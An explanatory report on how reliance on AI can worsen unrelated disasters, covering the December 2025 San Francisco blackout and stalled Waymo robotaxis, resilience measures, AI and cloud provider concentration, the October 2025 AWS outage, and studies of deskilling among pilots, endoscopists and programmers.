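# How dependence on AI could make other catastrophes worse

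## What does it mean for dependence on AI to make a disaster worse?

Artificial intelligence now does some of the work in hospitals, transport, utilities and offices, and it needs electricity, networks and people to maintain it. A disaster that takes these away can stop the work AI was doing, in addition to the damage it causes directly. The total harm can then be greater than if people had still been doing that work themselves. The disaster doesn't have to involve AI. It could be an earthquake, a pandemic, a war or a fire in an electrical substation.

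### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had several hundred driverless taxis on the road. Its cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, and for most of the afternoon this worked. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo 2026), these requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers slowed, and cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

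Accounts of the scale differ because they mix up cars and stoppages. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, while Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm, and they logged 1,593 stoppages, meaning halts of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA's figure therefore counts stoppages, almost two per car on average. It is a rough guide to how much the cars obstructed traffic, since by Waymo's account it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving off by itself. In the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car by hand, and some of those cars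 were parked out of the way of traffic. The city does not know how long the others blocked the road, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026.

The harm to emergency services is easier to establish in individual cases than in total. The city's main record is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. A transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Even at the substation fire, the first crew had to stop and move a Waymo car so that other units could get in. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency counted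 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

City officials caution that their records cannot cleanly separate the cars' effects from the blackout's, and that the large majority of that day's emergency calls did not involve driverless cars. A few hundred cars made a bad evening somewhat worse, and the case is useful because it is small enough to examine in detail.

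### Three conditions for amplification

Dependence on AI makes a disaster worse when the disaster disables the AI, the need for the AI's work rises, and the fallback is weak. A fallback is the people, procedures and equipment that can do a job when the AI or computer system is unavailable. If any one of these three conditions is absent, most of the extra harm does not occur.

The blackout disabled the cars indirectly, by creating more requests for human help than Waymo's staff could handle promptly. The cars could still drive through intersections without working traffic lights, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months later, says that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is enough when requests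 are spread across times and places, and it had been enough in smaller outages. But if all 829 cars in the blackout had sent a request at once, each assistant would have had about twelve waiting, with nobody left for the other cities. Experts who spoke to Axios suspected instead that the cars had lost their mobile connection, since the blackout also took down cellular networks. Both explanations could be true, for different cars, but a surge of requests could only have reached the assistants if many of the cars were online.

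At the same time, the city's emergency line took 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. The BART rail system and the city's light rail both cut service, so some people needed another way home. Others didn't, because officials had told residents to stay in. The city most needed its streets clear, and the stalled cars were blocking them.

A driverless car has no driver to fall back on, as a taxi does, so it relies on a remote assistant, then a hotline, then whoever is nearest. That turned out to be firefighters and police. At the March hearing, the head of the city's emergency department described them as "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", The Voice of San Francisco reported. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a nearly opposite view from William Riggs,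 an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, who thinks the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to go without the human check. If he is right, the check, which was meant as a safeguard, prolonged the jams.

Waymo has since moved partly in that direction. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This should help when traffic signals are dark, if the message reaches the cars, but it does less for other emergencies. Waymo cars were part of the gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. The mayor wrote afterwards that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly failed. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company had paused service after its cars caused jams on flooded streets. Five days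 later, Waymo withdrew service before the next storm arrived, according to *Waymo Halts San Francisco Robotaxi Service as Powerful Storms, King Tides Approach* (Focal News, 2026).

### Using AI and depending on it

Withdrawing robotaxis early keeps the streets clear, but it also takes away rides. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, objected in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) that an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital. This is a problem only if the technician has no other way to travel, and so depends on robotaxis rather than just using them. People depend on a tool if, without it, their work would stop or be done dangerously badly, rather than just more slowly. San Francisco in 2025 used robotaxis but did not depend on them, since most people could take a bus or a taxi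 with a driver. It would come to depend on the same robotaxis once the drivers had found other jobs and the bus routes had closed. Dependence is determined as much by the alternatives as by the AI, so it can grow even if the AI doesn't change. How far it has grown varies a good deal between services.

Dependence also comes in two forms, which cause harm at different times. Run-time dependence means that a service needs AI at every moment it operates. Passengers in a driverless taxi, for example, notice a failure within seconds. Build-time dependence means that a service runs without AI but needs it to be changed, repaired or extended. A water utility would depend on AI in this way if AI agents wrote and maintained its control software. If the utility lost access to the AI, the pumps would keep running, and staff might not notice a difference for weeks. They would have trouble when a part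 failed or a flood forced engineers to run the plant in a new way, because no one on the staff would understand the code. Disasters force changes of this kind, so a service that looks safe on an ordinary day can still be badly exposed.

In both forms AI acts as a vulnerability multiplier, meaning that it increases the harm a disaster does without causing the disaster. This fits the usual analysis of risk. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* describes risk as a function of the hazard, the vulnerability of whatever it strikes, and the consequences. Dependence on AI does not change the hazard. The substation would have burned whether or not San Francisco had robotaxis. The more familiar worry is that AI will itself cause a catastrophe, by pursuing aims its makers did not intend or by helping someone build a weapon. But an AI system that works exactly as its makers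 intended can still be a vulnerability multiplier, because it can make a disaster worse just by stopping. The same system can also do a great deal of good the rest of the time. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers do. Whether such gains outweigh the losses in a disaster is a separate question.

### What AI runs on

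How a disaster could stop AI in many places at once depends on AI's physical parts. A model is the AI itself, a very large file of numbers. Its developer arrives at the numbers by training, which means repeatedly adjusting them against huge quantities of text, images or other data until the outputs are good. Each time someone puts a question to the model, a computer has to do an enormous number of multiplications with those numbers. AI chips are processors that can do many of these multiplications at once. A data center is a building full of computers, with a heavy electricity supply, cooling equipment and fast network links. Cloud companies rent out these computers. They group data centers in the same part of the world into a cloud region, which customers treat as a single place to run their software.

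When a disaster damages AI systems, it mostly destroys compute, the processing capacity available to train and run models. A model can survive the loss of a building if the company has a copy on another continent, but chips can't be copied. Some AI doesn't need a data center from moment to moment. A Waymo car carries its driving software on board, and small models run on a laptop. But businesses mostly reach large models over a network, so a hospital can lose access to one because of a fault a thousand kilometers away, even if its own power and computers still work.

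Lewis and Petit, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describe a supplier as upstream of its customers. They define a first-order dependency as one on something a user receives directly, and a second-order dependency as one on something the supplier needs. A hospital that buys AI software to sort incoming patients has a first-order dependency on the software firm. It has second-order dependencies on the cloud region where the software runs and, through that, on a power grid elsewhere. The hospital's own generator doesn't protect it from a failure in either.

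### How failures combine

A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. In San Francisco, the fire disabled the substation, which cut power to the traffic signals. At the dark signals, cars sent remote assistants a surge of requests, and one stopped car held up an ambulance. In a common-mode failure, several services fail at once because they share a component, such as a cloud region or a model. The 829 cars shared their software and a single pool of assistants. Human drivers also hesitate at dead signals, but they do so independently and for different lengths of time. In a commentary for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for an operator that handles each car without accounting for the others.

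The most dangerous combination is a joint failure, in which the same disaster disables AI and increases the need for the work AI was doing. Suppose a city has a serious emergency on one day in a hundred, and its AI is down on one day in a hundred. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on one day in ten thousand, or about once in 27 years. If the emergencies cause the outages, they coincide three or four times a year, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise 99% availability in both cases.

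### A measure of lost service

Engineers often describe a disaster with a resilience curve, which plots how much of a service is running over time, from the shock until full recovery. The area between the curve and the line for full service is the total loss. *On evaluating system resilience by the degree of order disruption* measures a power system's loss in megawatts, so the total over time is in megawatt-hours. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) calculates the same area for the service that people receive, whereas earlier work on earthquakes tracked the condition of the infrastructure. For a power network, *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) equates the area with the sum of each part's contribution to the loss multiplied by the time that part takes to restore.

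If AI fails completely and stays down for a fixed time, the area is a rectangle:

Service lost = s × (1 − f) × T

Here s is the share of the work that AI was doing, f is the fraction of that share the fallback can replace, and T is the length of the outage. Say AI does 60% of the work and is out for ten days. If f is 0.9, the loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.6 days of full service. If f is 0.3, the loss is 0.6 × 0.7 × 10, or 4.2 days, which is seven times as much. A service with the better fallback would have to go 70 days without AI to lose that much.

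The fallback may also shrink as AI's share of the work grows, because an organization that gives more work to AI has less reason to keep the people who used to do it. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while f drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss from a ten-day outage rises from 0.2 days of service to 5.6. The loss is then 28 times as large, although AI's share of the work has only quadrupled.

These figures assume that need stays at its normal level. In a joint failure need rises, so even a fallback good enough for an ordinary outage can fall well short in a disaster. Suppose need rises by 40%, as emergency calls did in San Francisco, and the AI could have absorbed the increase had it been running. With s at 0.6 and f at 0.9, the people and the fallback together can still do 94% of a normal day's work, but 140% is now needed. Over ten days, the shortfall is 4.6 days of normal service, up from 0.6 at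 normal need. With the weaker fallback, it is 8.2 days.

The formula also counts every lost hour the same, so it can overstate or understate the harm. The true loss from a week of missed paperwork may be smaller than the calculation suggests, because an office can catch up. The formula understates the harm of a 40-minute delay to an ambulance patient, who cannot make up the time. By this measure San Francisco lost very little on 20 December, because other transport could replace many of the robotaxi rides and most of the service was back the next day. The serious harm came from stopped cars blocking other services, which s, f and T do not measure. They also leave out damage that spreads, although a fire that burns for an extra twenty minutes may destroy the house next door. If the AI keeps running but gives bad advice, T is zero and so is the calculated loss, even though people may keep following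 the advice because they have had no signal to switch to the fallback.

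## How much already depends on AI, and on how few providers?

VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put the share of American businesses that pay for AI at 50.6% in April 2026, using spending data from more than 50,000 customers of Ramp, an expense-management firm. Those customers may not be typical, and a company can pay for AI without depending on it. How much a company would lose in an outage depends on whether its AI advises people, makes decisions that people carry out, or acts on its own.

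### Four kinds of work

In logistics, AI often acts directly. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and it introduced an AI model to coordinate the robots' movements. This is run-time dependence, because a warehouse laid out for robots is hard to run by hand. AI also advises or decides on demand forecasts and delivery routes. If a software fault takes that AI offline, a dispatcher can work from yesterday's plan for a while, but the plan won't work if a flood has closed half the roads.

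In medicine, AI mostly advises. Two-thirds of the doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used it at work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, and the share has probably risen since. The most common use was paperwork, such as visit notes and billing codes. This run-time dependence is shallow, because doctors can still write the notes themselves, though they would see fewer patients. Software that flags urgent scans comes closer to deciding, because it changes which patient's scan a radiologist reads first. If it fails, radiologists go back to reading scans in the order they arrive, and the sickest patients wait longer.

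Power grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, though there are few counts of how many operators rely on it. Control-room staff and conventional software still decide which power plants run. The relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second follow fixed rules and need no AI. An operator who lost the forecasts would go back to older methods and keep more plants in reserve. This would cost more but it would work, so for now grids depend only weakly on AI to keep running.

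Among the expert professions, software is the furthest along in relying on AI and the best measured. AI agents write, test and change code themselves, usually with a person reviewing the result. Companies were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding tools by late 2026, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). The evaluation group METR (2026) cited an estimate that a single tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. The dependence is build-time, since finished code runs without the AI that wrote it. But it also affects the other three fields, because warehouses, hospitals and grids all run on code that someone has to repair.

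### What AI outages reveal

The best evidence on build-time dependence comes from people who trade cryptocurrency with automated programs. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, first built a registry of AI outages from vendors' status pages, archived copies and news reports. It lists 709 disruptions at 17 model vendors from January 2025 to October 2026, counting only those that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and one day. At least one vendor had a disruption during 2,215 of the 15,600 hours studied, or about one hour in seven. A disruption may be a slowdown or a run of errors, so this does not mean that AI was unavailable for a seventh of the time.

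Wu then matched the registry against Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there install their programs on the blockchain itself, so the same public record shows when someone releases a new program and every trade that the program goes on to make. Wu identified 8,997 addresses that run or release such programs, and modeled how many of them released one each day. The model allows for the day of the week and the month, and for disruptions at OpenAI or Anthropic on that day and the three days before. Each hour of disruption multiplies the expected number by the same factor:

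Traders releasing a program = usual number × 0.951^H

H is the number of hours of disruption that day. For an eight-hour disruption, 0.951 to the eighth power is 0.67, so a third fewer traders release a program. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.92, so the drop is fairly certain but its size is much less so. Releases were also low two days later, at 0.66 of normal, and seem to have rebounded on the third day. The rebound made up only part of the shortfall, leaving releases about 15% below normal over the four days.

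Other explanations fit less well. The same people's releases of programs unrelated to trading barely changed, which suggests that general internet trouble was not the cause. The result also holds when Wu controls for same-day cloud outages. Programs already running kept trading while AI vendors were down, and trades that exploit price gaps between exchanges ran at 0.99 of their usual rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall, to between a quarter and a half of normal depending on the sample. Wu leaves this unresolved, because such sales come in bursts when prices drop and the shortfall did not consistently start and stop with the outages.

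The blockchain does not show who uses AI, so Wu infers it from the drop. One trader may hold many addresses, and some ways of updating a program do not show up in these counts. The running programs were also almost certain to be unaffected, because they have milliseconds to decide and a call to a large model takes seconds. An ambulance dispatcher or a customer-service desk can wait a few seconds for an answer, so it could well be using a language model. A trader who ships a program two days late loses some profit, but a water utility in the middle of a flood may not be able to wait that long.

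*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go four working days without language models and keep a diary. They kept working, but more slowly. Some worked overtime, put tasks off until the study was over, or sent emails they would normally have had a chatbot polish. Several had to ask colleagues for help, which they disliked, although two found the colleagues more useful than the chatbot. Most of this is use rather than dependence as the previous section defines it, but programming was the exception. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

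The study had only ten participants, chosen because they relied on the tools, so it can show what withdrawal is like but not how common any reaction is. It probably understates the effects of a real outage in one respect. The participants knew the withdrawal was coming and everyone around them still had AI, whereas a real outage would also affect their colleagues.

METR found the same reluctance by accident while studying how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In its first experiment, in early 2025, programmers picked their tasks and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. To METR's surprise, tasks took 19% longer with AI. It began repeating the experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, but a growing number of people declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding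 back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The new results leaned towards a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable because the people and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing.

Programmers' reluctance to work without AI may have been partly about money, since METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A programmer who refuses to do so for $50 an hour might still manage well in an emergency. The refusals are good evidence that habits changed within a year, but weaker evidence that programmers had lost the ability to work without AI.

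During outages, people post that their productivity has fallen by 90%. These claims are anecdotes, but METR's study suggests how someone could honestly arrive at that number. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. Without AI, output per hour on such a task falls by 90%. Few people spend their whole week on such tasks, though, and METR has found that developers judge their own speedup poorly. Trials of earlier coding assistants, which Wu cites, found that developers completed about a quarter more tasks with AI, so returning to their old pace would reduce their output by about 20%. Today's agents do far more, so the loss is probably larger now, but nobody has measured it well. In some jobs, there may be no loss. Wu also cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which found that customer-support staff who had used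 an AI assistant for months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. In other jobs, long use may erode skills instead.

### The companies behind the services

All these users rely on a few suppliers, and three companies rent out most of the world's cloud computing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) held 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share was 61%, compared with 62% a year earlier, even though the market grew by 55%. Data center ownership is similarly concentrated, with the three largest operators holding 58% of the capacity in the biggest class of data centers, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*.

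The market for the models themselves is more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey-based report on AI in business, estimates that companies spend $177 billion a year on deploying AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69% of it, up from 50% in 2025, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Businesses that build a model into their own software usually pay for each request, and Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 55% of that market, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. In coding tools, two companies have 70%, according to Rojas. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking of the three deserves some caution. Ramp's data, which count customers instead of dollars, show a much smaller lead for Anthropic. In April 2026, 34.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By August OpenAI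 was gaining ground again, according to Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026). In both Menlo's and Ramp's data, Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of everyone else.

Spending figures somewhat overstate the concentration. Open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, get only 4% of what American companies spend on models but handle 19% of the text, because they are so cheap. Their share of the text was 11% a year earlier. A business that already runs an open model in its own building can keep using it when a vendor has an outage.

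Data centers are also concentrated geographically. Northern Virginia has more of them than anywhere else, and the state legislature's auditors estimated in 2024 that it held 13% of the world's capacity. It also hosts the cloud region that InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular, which failed on 20 October 2025.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage began with a faulty entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses computers use to find each other on the internet. The entry was for DynamoDB in northern Virginia, a database service that AWS's customers use and many of its own services depend on. Automated programs keep the entry up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one of these programs was running unusually late and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. A second program then deleted the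 old set during a cleanup, which left the entry blank, and the automation could not repair it. From 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, nothing could make a new connection to the database by its usual name.

Engineers restored the entry by 2:25 am, but the outage went on for another twelve hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had been unable to reach the database, so its records of which servers it controlled had gradually expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, but engineers fixed it by limiting new requests and restarting machines in stages. By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new servers started without working connections. Automatic health checks registered this as a fault and removed working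 equipment from service. AWS reported full recovery at 2:20 pm.

The AWS outage was a common-mode failure, because hundreds of unrelated businesses shared one database entry without knowing it. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* describes disruption to banking, logistics and government. The same commentary counts 6.5 million website outages, but AWS's account does not include that figure. The failure also spread beyond Virginia. Some customers could not sign in to manage their systems in other regions. Users of one data-analysis service who logged in a certain way lost access worldwide for an hour and a half, because the software checked their identity in Virginia.

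Servers that were already running kept working throughout, but customers could not start new ones for most of the night and morning. Many services can manage without new servers on a quiet day, but when a hospital network or an emergency hotline has to expand quickly in a disaster, being unable to start them could be the most serious loss.

### Why a second vendor may not be a backup

Many companies seem to have a spare AI vendor already. In January 2026, about 79% of the businesses on Ramp that paid for Anthropic also paid for OpenAI (Ramp, 2026). A second vendor should help a great deal on ordinary days. In Wu's registry, each of the two had problems roughly 5% of the time. If those problems were unrelated, both would have problems at the same time 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), or about 40 hours in 22 months.

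Their problems are somewhat related. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Two vendors with competing models can therefore sit in the same cloud region, and a customer has no easy way to find out. A single 14-hour failure there that took down both would add about a third to the 40 hours. Vendors can also share a network company. Oh and colleagues note that a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, disrupted ChatGPT among many other services. Even if two vendors have separate suppliers, a failure at one may send its customers to the other all at once, much as the blackout sent Waymo's cars to the same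 remote assistants. Renting from several clouds can also protect a vendor, if it keeps enough spare capacity in one to take over from another.

It is hard to say how often the shared layers are to blame, because 95% of vendors' reports give no cause. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a faulty update or change of settings, and 19% from too much demand. But vendors may be more willing to explain an outage when someone else was at fault.

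Studies from inside Microsoft use better data but cover fewer services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyzes 156 serious incidents on one of the company's AI platforms between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, for example when requests timed out or memory ran short, and about 20% began in the underlying machines and network. About 96% affected only a single endpoint, one of the addresses customers use to reach a model. A second vendor, or just a second copy of the model, is a good fallback for such faults. No outage on the scale of the AWS one occurred during those three months, so the data are little help in estimating how often such outages happen.

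*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. It attributes 27% of serious incidents to infrastructure, 25% to settings and 22% to bugs in code. Generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to fix than those in other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, caught 38% of them, compared with 14% in other services, though monitoring has probably improved since then. In 14.5% of the serious cases, the service stayed up but returned bad output or misapplied its content filters. A customer with a second vendor on standby would have had no alarm to prompt a switch. If many organizations use the same model, they can all receive the same bad answer.

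## Do people lose the skills they would need without AI?

The programmers who refused $50 an hour to work without AI could probably still have done the work, but it is harder to say whether they could in ten years. Engineers asked the same question long before AI, when computers took over running factories and aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic answer in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases, such as a fault nobody foresaw. But the routine work was also the operator's practice for those cases. When the computer hands back control, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than average after getting less practice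 than before.

According to Bainbridge, the finer points of manual control, such as timing, fade first. An expert moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. After years of watching a screen, a former expert may handle the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own mistakes. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Even an operator who has forgotten nothing lacks a sense of what the plant is doing when they suddenly take over from a computer. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden takeover doesn't leave time for that.

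Telling operators to watch the computer does not help much, because people's attention lapses after about half an hour with a display where almost nothing happens. The operators at one plant Bainbridge knew of seem to have understood the problem, since managers had to be present on the night shift to stop them from switching the process to manual.

*Ironies of Automation* anticipates most of the later research, though it offers few numbers of its own and its argument about chemical plants may not fully apply to hospitals. The points it anticipates include the one that matters most over decades, that skills may be lost between generations. The automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that their successors would be as skilled.

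Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided. It happens to experts, whose skill decays without practice, and to newcomers, who never acquire the skill. Organizations can also lose the ability by dropping the staff, manuals and equipment that unaided work requires. These losses happen at different speeds, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

### What pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record of experts handing work to machines, and Fortune (2025) cites it as a field where people have relied on automation at the expense of safety. The best-known case is Air France flight 447, in June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that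 the copilots had had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. The autopilot almost always flies at cruising height, so they had never learned the skill in the first place.

Casner and colleagues tested for skill loss directly in a 2014 study, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hands-on flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practiced it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks. The results only partly match what Bainbridge expected, since manual control held up better than mental skill. They are also a bad sign for work with AI, because most of that work is mental.

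Regulators and airlines have tried to prevent this loss of skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in ordinary conditions. Airline pilots also train regularly in simulators. Bainbridge had proposed both remedies, with operators either taking manual control for part of each shift or practicing on a simulator, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Doctors and programmers generally have no comparable duty to practice without AI.

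### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most cited evidence that AI itself erodes experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor watches. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

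Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. They excluded each center's first 100 examinations after the change.

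The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the busier schedule alone could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months,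 and thought they might only have changed their habits.

The study's figures give further reasons for caution. About two-thirds of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. Rates also fell most at the centers where they had been highest, as tends to happen when an unusually good spell ends. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their unaided rate before it was introduced. A change affecting every examination, such as a different mix of patients, would explain that, but so would doctors looking less carefully whether the software was on or off. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

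*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) has far better data on a different question, whether the software helps while it is running. The researchers randomly chose which US veterans' hospitals received it first. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals that had the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. This is strong evidence that the software helps, but it doesn't show how the doctors would do if they lost it, and the researchers state that deskilling "remains undetermined". The veterans' health system has decided to buy the software for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. That will leave no comparison group, so it may soon be harder to find out whether doctors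 lose skills.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues measured doctors' unaided performance over three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered a single center, and its team included developers of the AI software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter, notes that doctors in the study found more large adenomas and cancers without the software than with it. The letter attributes this to the software distracting doctors with trivial growths, which would be a fault in AI assistance rather than a loss of skill. The study was not randomized, however, so the patients examined with and without the software may simply have differed.

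Based on these studies, rapid skill loss in experts is possible but not likely. Reduced attention fits the Polish result at least as well as lost skill does. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. The difference matters in a disaster because doctors who have stopped looking carefully can start again within days, while those who have lost the skill need retraining. Even if the Polish result is taken at face value, the doctors still found adenomas about four-fifths as often as before.

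### What newcomers don't learn

Every doctor in the Polish study had learned the job without AI, but trainees may not get that chance. An editorial published with the veterans' study warned that the software could be a crutch that hides gaps in trainees' skill until someone takes it away (quoted in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

The closest thing to a test is an experiment with programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Both groups had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation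 of coding skills* (2026). The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the skill a programmer would most need in an outage. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four developers who had it do all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. Over half the participants had coded for seven years or more, so the trial shows how experienced people learn a new tool rather than how beginners learn a profession. The assistant only answered questions in a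 chat window, and Anthropic, where the research took place, expects agents that do the coding themselves to have a larger effect.

AI may also reduce newcomers' contact with the colleagues they learn from. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), programmers reported that when they work with AI, they review less of other people's code and get less feedback on their own from instructors and supervisors. These are self-reports, but a quiz on one library would not measure this kind of loss.

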